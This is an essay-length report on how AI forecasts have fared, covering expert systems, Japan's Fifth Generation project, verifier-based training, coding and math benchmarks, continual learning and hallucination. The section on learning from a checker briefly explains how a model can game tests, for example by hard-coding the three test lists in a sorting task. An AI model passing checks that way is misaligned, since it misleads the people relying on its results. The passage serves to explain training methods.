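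4. If the battery is flat and five years old or less, recharge it.
5. If the engine turns but won't start and the fuel gauge is at zero, add fuel.

Suppose a driver reports an engine that won't turn, dim headlights and a seven-year-old battery. The program applies rule 1 and adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. That fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 3, so the program recommends a new battery. It can display the rules it used, which made such systems easy to explain to customers.

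But a corroded cable also dims the headlights, and this program would tell the driver to replace a good battery. Programmers call this brittleness. The system works on the cases its authors thought of and can fail badly on others, without any sign of error. Adding a rule about cables isn't enough, because rule 1 would still apply. Someone has to rewrite rule 1 and then check every rule that depends on it.

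Expert systems took more work to maintain as they grew. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose compatible parts for customers' computers, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and the company's engineers were changing about half of them every year as products changed. Many other buyers could not afford that much maintenance. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that the AI industry, which included expert systems, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before many companies failed to deliver on extravagant promises.

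Useful expert systems stayed in use after the boom ended. The Japanese firm Sekisui estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year with one, according to a 1994 release from the Stanford University News Service. Expert systems therefore met a demand where the task was narrow and the savings covered the upkeep.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for this sort of reasoning. The machines would run many processors at once and use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions. The technical goal was to build, within ten years, a prototype with 1,000 processors that could draw between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, according to an account by Koichi Furukawa reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer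 System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

JIPDEC had described a much more ambitious project, with computers that would translate languages, answer questions, learn, and have intelligence that would "approach that of a human being". Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who evaluated the project, wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the public had mistaken such visions for its final targets. He has a point about the engineers' plan, but the mistake was understandable for readers of JIPDEC's report.

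The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). It also frightened the United States, where the Defense Department began its own ten-year programme, which cost about $1 billion.

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Japanese machine had 64 processors by October 1989. The project ended in March 1993 after 11 years instead of ten, an overrun ratio of only 1.1. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* records that it produced five models of parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors. That was about half the promised number. The project also produced a programming language, an operating system and much research on logic and parallel computing.

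Few customers wanted what Japan's Fifth Generation project produced. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the computer industry had moved in a different direction since 1982. The government was offering the software free to anyone, but much of it ran properly only on the project's own machines, so the ministry paid for two more years of work to move it to ordinary ones. Bibel put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought this was the wrong test for basic research and expected a large long-term effect. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* criticised the plan on the grounds that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, but credited the project with strengthening Japanese researchers' ties abroad and sending experienced staff back to industry.

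JIPDEC's more ambitious promise took much longer to fulfil. If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 marks the point when ordinary people could hold a useful conversation with a computer on almost any subject, the promised ten years became 40, an overrun ratio of about 4. ChatGPT's developers trained a neural network on enormous amounts of text, whereas the Japanese project had relied on explicit logic.

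### Too little money and too little computing power

A defender of the demand argument can reply that these efforts were tiny. Alphabet plans to spend more on AI in two days of 2026 than the whole Fifth Generation project cost, adjusted for inflation. The IBM 701 had about nine kilobytes of fast memory available for the 1954 demonstration and could do 2,000 multiplications a second, so it could not have run a neural translation system however much demand there was.

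This is a strong reason not to apply an overrun ratio of 10 to AI predictions made today. If a lack of computing power is holding back a field, and it becomes a billion times cheaper, progress can be much faster than before. Yngve expected something like this when he told ALPAC that translation, once possible, would become economical because computers were advancing quickly.

But the forecasters of 1954 didn't know that they needed vastly more computing power. The 701's developers called it "overdesigned" for translation because it had many functions the task did not require, and Dostert thought the main problem was linguistic analysis. A bigger translation budget also wouldn't have done much to supply that computing power. ALPAC found that spending on language processing had contributed little to improving hardware, which the computer industry had developed with its own money for other customers.

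The Japanese project treated computing power as part of the problem and spent heavily on it, but its machines were far too small to train anything like ChatGPT, and its researchers designed them for a different method. A company with today's budgets can fix a shortage of computing power much faster than anyone could in 1982, but only if its researchers have correctly identified what is missing.

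## Coding and mathematics: fast progress where answers can be checked

The forecasters of 1954 and 1982 had far too little computing power, and no method that would have made good use of more. By 2025, AI companies had the computing power and such a method, at least for problems whose answers could be checked automatically, quickly and reliably. Programmers have tests and mathematicians have proof checkers, and AI has advanced in both fields faster than most people expected.

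### Learning from a checker

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A developer starts with a language model already trained on a large amount of human text, so that some of its guesses are sensible. The developer gives it tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems with tests or competition questions with numerical answers. The model makes many attempts at each task, and a program scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training software then adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the text of the passing attempts and less likely to produce the text of the failing ones.

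In one common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's score is from the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and they have to supply harder ones as it improves. More computing power also lets the model learn from harder tasks, because it can make more attempts at each one. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 47% chance in 64.

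In January 2025, DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* reported that one model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71% during this kind of training. The model had no worked solutions to imitate at that stage.

The model learns to satisfy the checker, which means learning the task only if the checker is good. If the tests for a sorting program use just three lists, a program that stores those three lists in sorted order will pass. Tests can also mislead when no one is cheating. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Testing only the first forty values would wrongly suggest that the formula always works. A proof checker avoids this problem by confirming that each step of an argument follows from the earlier ones, so the conclusion holds for every case.

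### Wei's rule

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Many tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, take much longer to solve than to check. Others are the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which depends on five conditions:

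1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei expected that within the next few years AI would solve any solvable problem that met all five conditions. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on problems of this kind by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. People can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests.

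The word "solvable" matters in that forecast because a task can be easy to check and still be impractical to solve. A computer can instantly check a guess at a random 20-character password, but a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of them easy to check. But he points out that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks therefore can't show that AI does worse on other tasks, because few people have measured its performance on those. His stronger argument is that a developer training a model will make faster progress if they can mark a million attempts overnight than if they have to wait years for each result.

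### Coding on benchmarks

The best-known record of progress in coding comes from SWE-bench, which gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and runs tests on the model's fix. At its release in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for errors, and its GPT-4o model solved 33%. The best score was 55% late that year, rose to 71.7% with OpenAI's o3 and, according to Epoch AI, reached 80.9% by the end of 2025, somewhat below what forecasters had expected.

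OpenAI then gave up on the benchmark, for reasons it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That comes to at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers would have trouble scoring much above 84%. But models had seen some of the answers in training, which raises their scores. Because of both problems, the last few points of progress reveal little about skill.

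Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On FrontierSWE v2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses private code licensed from companies, so leaked answers are less of a worry. Fable 5.1 had the best result on it, 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and they may be harder, so the gap between 38.8% and 80.9% doesn't measure how much leaked answers helped.

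### Rewriting Bun and Copilot

Programmers have long avoided rewriting large programs in another language. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite that a team expects to finish in nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He isn't a neutral judge,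 since he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

The rewrite depended on Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, but the tests missed 19 known faults. In one case, the Zig code updated a list inside a statement that looked like a safety check. Rust removes such statements from the finished program, so the list was no longer updated.

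GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub led the work, and the summary of his account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), says a rewrite of that size "wasn't affordable before agents". Toub's teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software, so GitHub's promotion of the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents is true only in a narrow sense, as Jovanović (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub estimated that the work took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026)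 reports that the team made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions along the way.

Rewrites suit AI agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex argues that new software is harder, since often nobody can check automatically whether a feature should exist or how it should feel to use. For example, agents run by the coding company Cursor wrote a web browser of more than a million lines, which could display Google's home page but had many bugs. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a maintainer of Servo, an established browser engine, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti". By November, more than 1,000 copies of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had worked for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop, Hindustan Times reports. Checking that an operating system starts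 is much easier than checking whether other programmers could maintain it for ten years.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and human experts marked them. OpenAI's team said that reaching this level had required going beyond training on clear-cut, checkable answers. Wei's rule is therefore too narrow if it means that AI can improve only where a computer marks the answers.

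Progress on harder problems was also fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with automatically checkable answers, rose from 2% in late 2024 (24% counting o3) to 40.7% by the end of 2025.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, but as with the forty primes above, checking cases did not prove it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working on it intensively with Claude on 6 October 2026 and had a proof by mid-November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge set the direction, and Claude contributed important ideas for combining existing techniques. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge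 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

The work with Claude generated more than 250,000 pages, which no referee could read in a reasonable time. Thomas Hales had a similar problem with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. He announced it in 1998, and after several years the referees said only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Alpöge instead published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Head Topics reports that two independent checkers accepted it, one in about 3 minutes and the other in about 28.

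People still had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement without relying on a hidden assumption. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the day after its release. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. A forecast about the proof would therefore resolve very differently from one about the prize.

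AI can also translate existing proofs into checkable form. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The older Claude Opus 5.5 completed 26% of the job after 18 hours, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Progress has also been rapid outside mathematics on questions with definite answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions from many subjects, with short answers that a computer can compare with a key. When Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Journal du Net reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026.

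But Fable 5.2 had tools, such as web search, and the earlier models did not. Some of the 66-point rise therefore comes from looking things up or running calculations, and we can't tell how much from the two scores alone. The higher score may still be more relevant to a customer who will use the model with the same tools. It is a weaker guide to questions without an answer key, where the customer can't easily tell a correct answer from one that is plausible but wrong.

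### Demand against checkability

Coding and pure mathematics make a useful test of the demand argument because their markets are so different. GitHub put the number of developers using Copilot at more than 20 million in a blog post, *Copilot*. Pure mathematics has hardly any customers, and a $1 million prize means little to a company that spends billions on computing. If we sort five problems by the direct demand for a solution and by how easily a computer can check one, we get this table:

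| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **High direct demand** | Coding | Factual reliability, driving, household robots |
| **Low direct demand** | Pure mathematics | None of these five |

Factual reliability is in the right-hand column because checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Driving is there because the most serious failures are rare and dangerous to cause on purpose. A household robot has to attempt each task in real time, and someone may have to clean up after each attempt.

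Coding and mathematics both advanced quickly. If direct demand set the pace, coding would have advanced about as fast as driving and household robots, and pure mathematics would have been far behind. This suggests that a large market is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast progress. Five cases can't show much more than that, especially since their outcomes were known before anyone drew the table. Coding and mathematics also share advantages besides checkable answers. They need no physical equipment, failed attempts do no harm, and models can learn from huge amounts of public code and mathematical writing. Factual reliability is the fairest comparison with coding, because both involve the same models and only text.

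Problems that are hard to check can also become easier to check. For instance, engineers can build a simulator that scores a robot's attempts quickly and safely. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, Hindustan Times reports. But a better checker may not be the reason, because Fable 5.2 also improved on tasks it was not specifically trained for. A simulation also leaves out much of the mess in a real kitchen. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that people will increasingly use language models to check a document's facts and logic. That could make it easier to train models to be factually reliable, although a model may miss mistakes that it would have made itself.

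Pure mathematics may belong in the top row. AI companies have reasons to work on it even though nobody buys theorems. Working on it could teach models to reason in ways that help with the coding and office work that customers do pay for, and a famous proof is good publicity. According to Mint, Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission before announcing his result, because the company was about to make news with its stock market debut.

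This is a good objection to any claim that mathematics advanced without commercial demand, but it doesn't explain why companies succeeded with mathematics before household robots. A robot that could reliably clean a kitchen would be at least as good an advertisement, and it would also sell. Checkability could explain the difference. In the idea production function, demand increases research effort, and a good checker increases the number of useful ideas each unit of effort yields. Companies may also have put more effort into mathematics because they expected quick results, so the effects of demand and checkability are hard to separate.

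Spending figures for each problem would help show whether checkability or demand better explains progress. If companies had spent as much on factual reliability as on mathematics and still made less progress, the difference would have to come from the problems themselves. Training otherwise identical models with and without mathematics, then comparing their coding, could test whether mathematics is a useful training ground. The best evidence would come from a problem that suddenly became easier to check while its market stayed the same size. Faster progress soon afterwards without a matching rise in spending would favour checkability, while progress that sped up only after spending rose would favour demand. Lean doesn't provide such a case, because it had existed for more than a decade before language models could make full use of it.

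## Continual learning: a prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 is a useful test of the demand argument, because continual learning is valuable and hard to check. A computer can check a Lean proof in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether an AI system has learned a job. Someone has to give the system real work, see whether it improves, and then test whether it can still do what it could do before.

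### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors on the current examples. Developers freeze the weights before release partly for safety. Transformer points out that if user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a chatbot to be racist. Developers also freeze them because further training can destroy what the model learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

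A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the problem. Suppose task A needs w = 2, task B needs w = 6, and the error on each task is the squared distance between w and the value that task needs. A developer trains the model on A and then on B, and each step of training on B moves w half the remaining distance to 6.

| | Weight | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 2 | 0 | 16 |
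| One step on B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two steps on B | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Three steps on B | 5.5 | 12.25 | 0.25 |

The error on A played no part in the training on B, so nothing stopped the weight from moving away from 2. The developer could mix examples from A into the training on B, which is called replay. With equal amounts of each task, the weight settles at 4 and the error is 4 on both. The developer could also penalise movement away from the old value. If the penalty is 3 × (w − 2)², the weight settles at 3, with an error of 1 on A and 9 on B. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which a system forgets if it changes too easily but can't learn if it changes too little.

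Real models have billions of weights, so some setting of them will often do both tasks well, but training on B alone does not steer the model towards it. Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) describes experiments in which networks that had stopped performing an old task still held much of the relevant information in their earlier layers. Retraining the output layers could recover the old skill fairly easily.

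Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) wrote in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* that the field lacked a theory of when and why continual learning fails, and they proposed one.

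Solving forgetting would still leave other problems. Lampinen describes a loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. Data is also scarce. A person can learn a good deal from one day at work, but Patel points out that a single session gives a model far too few examples to improve its weights much.

### What people expected

Patel drew wide attention to the problem in June 2025 with an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools with language models and found that the models, unlike his human editors, didn't improve with practice. He called this a "huge huge problem" and could not see how anyone would solve it within a few years. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well after six months on the job as a human would. Kokotajlo replied with even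 odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

In August 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Douglas made his prediction for 2026 after that. Both men could see unpublished research, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But Amodei didn't say what the evidence was, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it concerned changes to the weights, better use of long contexts or something else.

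Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought Patel was asking for the wrong thing. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he argued that companies only had to keep scaling up their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. He wrote that language models would learn, though not as humans do. He compared this to aviation, where engineers improved on the Wright brothers' aeroplane instead of trying to build a bird. Patel and Lambert could therefore agree on all the technical facts and still disagree about whether the problem was solved.

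Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was more sceptical about the research itself. He told Transformer that even the newest methods relied on people to supply prepared data and to control which parts of the model changed and when. To learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Nobody had shown a system that could do all this.

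In the summer of 2025, a user of the online forum LessWrong made the boldest forecast, giving a probability of about 75% that a new kind of model would match GPT-4 by 1 February 2026, with at most a tenth as many parameters, while constantly updating its weights. One reason was that a model with only 27 million parameters had done remarkably well on a set of visual puzzles. The organisation behind the puzzles then found that replacing the model's design with an ordinary one worked about as well. Like Dostert in 1954, the forecaster had extrapolated from success on a narrow task to general language. No model matching the forecast appeared by the deadline, which gives a Brier score of 0.56. Another user had put the chance at 10% and scored 0.01.

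### Longer contexts and written notes

The simplest way to make a model appear to learn is to put more text in its context window, where it can pick up a user's preferences. By 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words). But the model has to store a record of every token. Patel says this record takes 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. At that rate a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much memory as the model's weights, though newer designs compress the record. Amodei told Patel that models can also perform worse on long contexts if their developers trained them on shorter ones.

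Written notes take up much less space. In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, software keeps documents outside the model, searches them for passages relevant to a request and adds those passages to the context. Chatbots remember their users in a similar way.

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long such a system could last. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the company may have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them. A model that keeps only 1,000 tokens of notes a day and stores the details in searchable files would take 500 days to fill the same space.

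Writing good notes is hard for a model because it has to judge what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. The essay suggests training this skill directly. The model finishes a task and writes notes, a fresh copy uses them on several other tasks, and the model is rewarded for how well the copy does, with a penalty for long notes. A computer could then score part of a problem that is otherwise hard to check, though the author had not tried this.

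Patel doubts that any notes could be good enough. He imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone once and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. However many students do this, none will play well at the first attempt. The analogy is convincing for skills that people can't put into words, but much of what an office worker learns in six months, such as who approves invoices, can be written down.

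### Methods that change the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In the one-weight example, the developer would keep w at 2 and train an extra weight of 4 that the system adds only for task B. Both errors would then be zero, provided that the system correctly identifies the task.

In a real model, one layer might multiply its input x by a grid of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B and A:

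output = Wx + BAx

If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. The developer can always remove A and B to get the old model back. But if the developer trains the same A and B on one task after another, later tasks can overwrite earlier ones.

LoRA works on commercial models, and Google lets customers use it to adjust Gemini. Transformer reports that LoRA suits small changes but not large new skills, and compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

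Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a larger core model. The core stays frozen while the memory network's weights change as it processes text. The more the text differs from the network's predictions, the bigger the change, so the network mostly stores surprising information. Google's researchers tested versions with up to 760 million parameters on language tasks and on finding facts in very long texts. They did not test whether a model in daily use got better at a job over several months.

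Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, divides a model into parts that learn at different speeds. Suppose a fast weight moves 50% of the remaining distance towards a new value at each step, and a slow weight moves 1%. After ten steps, the fast weight has covered 99.9% of the original distance and the slow one less than 10%. The fast weights can therefore take in new information quickly while the slow ones preserve older knowledge.

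This is the method behind HOPE, Google's small experimental model. HOPE's tests did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Liu thought that the idea was not new and that HOPE was probably just forgetting "a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the method would be enough for continual learning.

In June 2026, Patel described on-policy self-distillation, a way to move what a model learns in its context into its weights. The developer uses two copies of the same model, a teacher with a long work session in its context and a student without it. The student attempts a task, and the training software adjusts the student's weights so that its prediction for each successive word comes closer to the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as if it remembered the session.

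Self-distillation needs no outside checker, and it gives the student feedback on every word instead of one score at the end. But if the teacher has learned the wrong lesson from the session, the student will learn it too. Patel presents the method as promising but reports no test of it on an assistant that serves many different customers.

### Grading the prediction in December 2026

Douglas named no threshold, so his prediction needs to be judged against more than one. A lenient threshold is useful memory in products, meaning that a generally available assistant keeps information from earlier sessions and uses it to do later work better. AI companies have met this threshold, but ChatGPT and Claude could already remember things about their users in 2025, and Lambert wrote in August of that year that ChatGPT's memory had become far better. If Douglas meant only this, he was predicting something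 that had largely happened.

The memory still causes odd mistakes. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (Pathways AI, 2026) says that Claude often ends an answer with something irrelevant it remembers about the user, such as connecting a question about fruit flies to a job search.

A strict threshold for continual learning requires a general-purpose model in public use to learn a new skill from its work by changing its weights, keep the skill in later sessions, and do no worse on tests of its old skills. By 5 December 2026, no leading AI company appeared to have released such a model. Pathways AI describes continual learning in 2026 as putting text files into the model's context. On 24 November, Patel (2026) still said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lacked basic learning capabilities, although earlier that month he had brought forward his forecast for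 superintelligence to 2030.

The prediction is therefore correct under the lenient threshold and, with less than four weeks left, very likely wrong under the strict one. A company could have a working method that it has not announced, but that would not meet the strict threshold, which requires public use.

A threshold in between would count any change to the weights. Under Manifold's prediction-market question *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, LoRA updates between sessions and memory networks like the one in Titans would count, but stored text would not. The question covers leading general models, but some narrower products already update their weights while in use. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, according to Patel. But it learns which suggestions its users as a whole accept,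 not how one company works.

Continual learning has also had narrow successes in factories. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and Bosch could not feasibly keep all its old sensor data for retraining. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

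MVTec, which makes software for industrial cameras, added a feature in June 2026 for adapting to changing production conditions, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). Such systems make one kind of prediction, so an engineer can list the skills they had before adapting and test them all, which nobody can do for a model that writes code, gives medical information and drafts contracts.

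Patel's prediction for 2026 was more cautious than Douglas's. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected the AI companies to release something they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning might be another five to ten years away. He compared continual learning to learning from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which companies were still improving years later. If progress is this gradual, there may never be a point when everyone agrees the problem is solved.

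### What would still stand between a method and a product

The strict threshold went unmet despite ample money and interest. Several methods worked on small models or narrow tasks, but researchers had not publicly shown that any worked on a large general model. Even a method that did might be too expensive to sell.

AI companies keep costs down by running many customers' requests through the same weights at once. In August 2026, Patel estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 responses at once. A large company could generate that much work for its own version of the weights. A single customer with a personal version might need more than 100 times as much computing power for each response. LoRA could avoid much of this increase because customers would still share the main weights, but the product would have LoRA's limits.

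A model that keeps changing is also harder to test for safety. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume that the base model stays the same. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that learns after release. So a cautious company could have a working method and decide not to use it.

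### How good notes weaken the incentive

A company deciding whether to pay for research should care about how much a solution would add to what it can already sell, whereas the demand argument usually starts from the solution's total value. Suppose a customer would pay $1,000 a month for an assistant that forgets everything, $1,800 for one with good notes and $2,000 for one that really learns. Real learning is worth an extra $1,000 a month before anyone has good notes, but only an extra $200 afterwards. If separate weights cost $300 a month more to run, nobody will then sell the learning model, even though customers value it most.

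In reply to Patel's 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that ordinary further training could probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company had turned it into an easy product. He guessed that developers had easier ways to improve their models, and that something other than learning was usually the main obstacle. Frequent new releases also discourage this kind of training, because a customer who has trained a personal version of one model may have to start again a few months later or fall behind, while a folder of notes can be moved to the new model in seconds.

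But AI companies have their own reasons to want real learning, even if their customers are content with notes. Patel estimates that between 30% and 50% of a leading company's computing power goes to serving users, and almost none of that work improves the model. A company that could learn from it would have training data that its rivals could not copy. Patel also expects real learning to lock customers in, which notes do less effectively.

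Good notes may even help solve continual learning. Self-distillation needs a teacher that has learned the right lessons from its context, so any improvement in learning from context makes the teacher better. The incentive to solve continual learning also stays strong where notes work badly. A household robot can't learn to fold laundry from a written description alone, and continual learning researcher Shibhansh Dohare stresses that a robot can face far more situations than a model that only handles text. For office work, though, Lambert may turn out to be right in practice, because most buyers won't care whether the weights change if notes become good enough.

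## Hallucination and other faults that buyers only partly penalise

Buyers care whether an assistant's answers are true. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the most promising market of the modern era awaits whoever builds a chatbot that doesn't make things up. Yet by its account, the industry had reduced hallucinations only moderately in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

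### Predictions from 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the problem would be in a "much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024) took its title from the view of a former Google AI researcher.

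The linguist Emily Bender disagreed with all such forecasts. "This isn't fixable," she said in August 2023, arguing that the technology doesn't match the uses people propose for it. Her remark became the basis of a prediction-market question, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* In late 2025, traders put the chance at 8%.

None of the optimists named a threshold. A problem can be "solvable" without anyone having solved it. Altman's "much better place" is so loose that he could reasonably have claimed it in August 2025, when OpenAI reported substantial improvements in GPT-5, although people were still talking about hallucination. Suleyman's forecast is easier to judge because "largely eliminated" is less open to interpretation. When he later wrote about what to expect in 2025, in *Agents of action*, he promised only that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate".

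### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks models difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 44 wrong and declines six has a hallucination rate of 44/50, or 88%, although only 44% of its responses are false.

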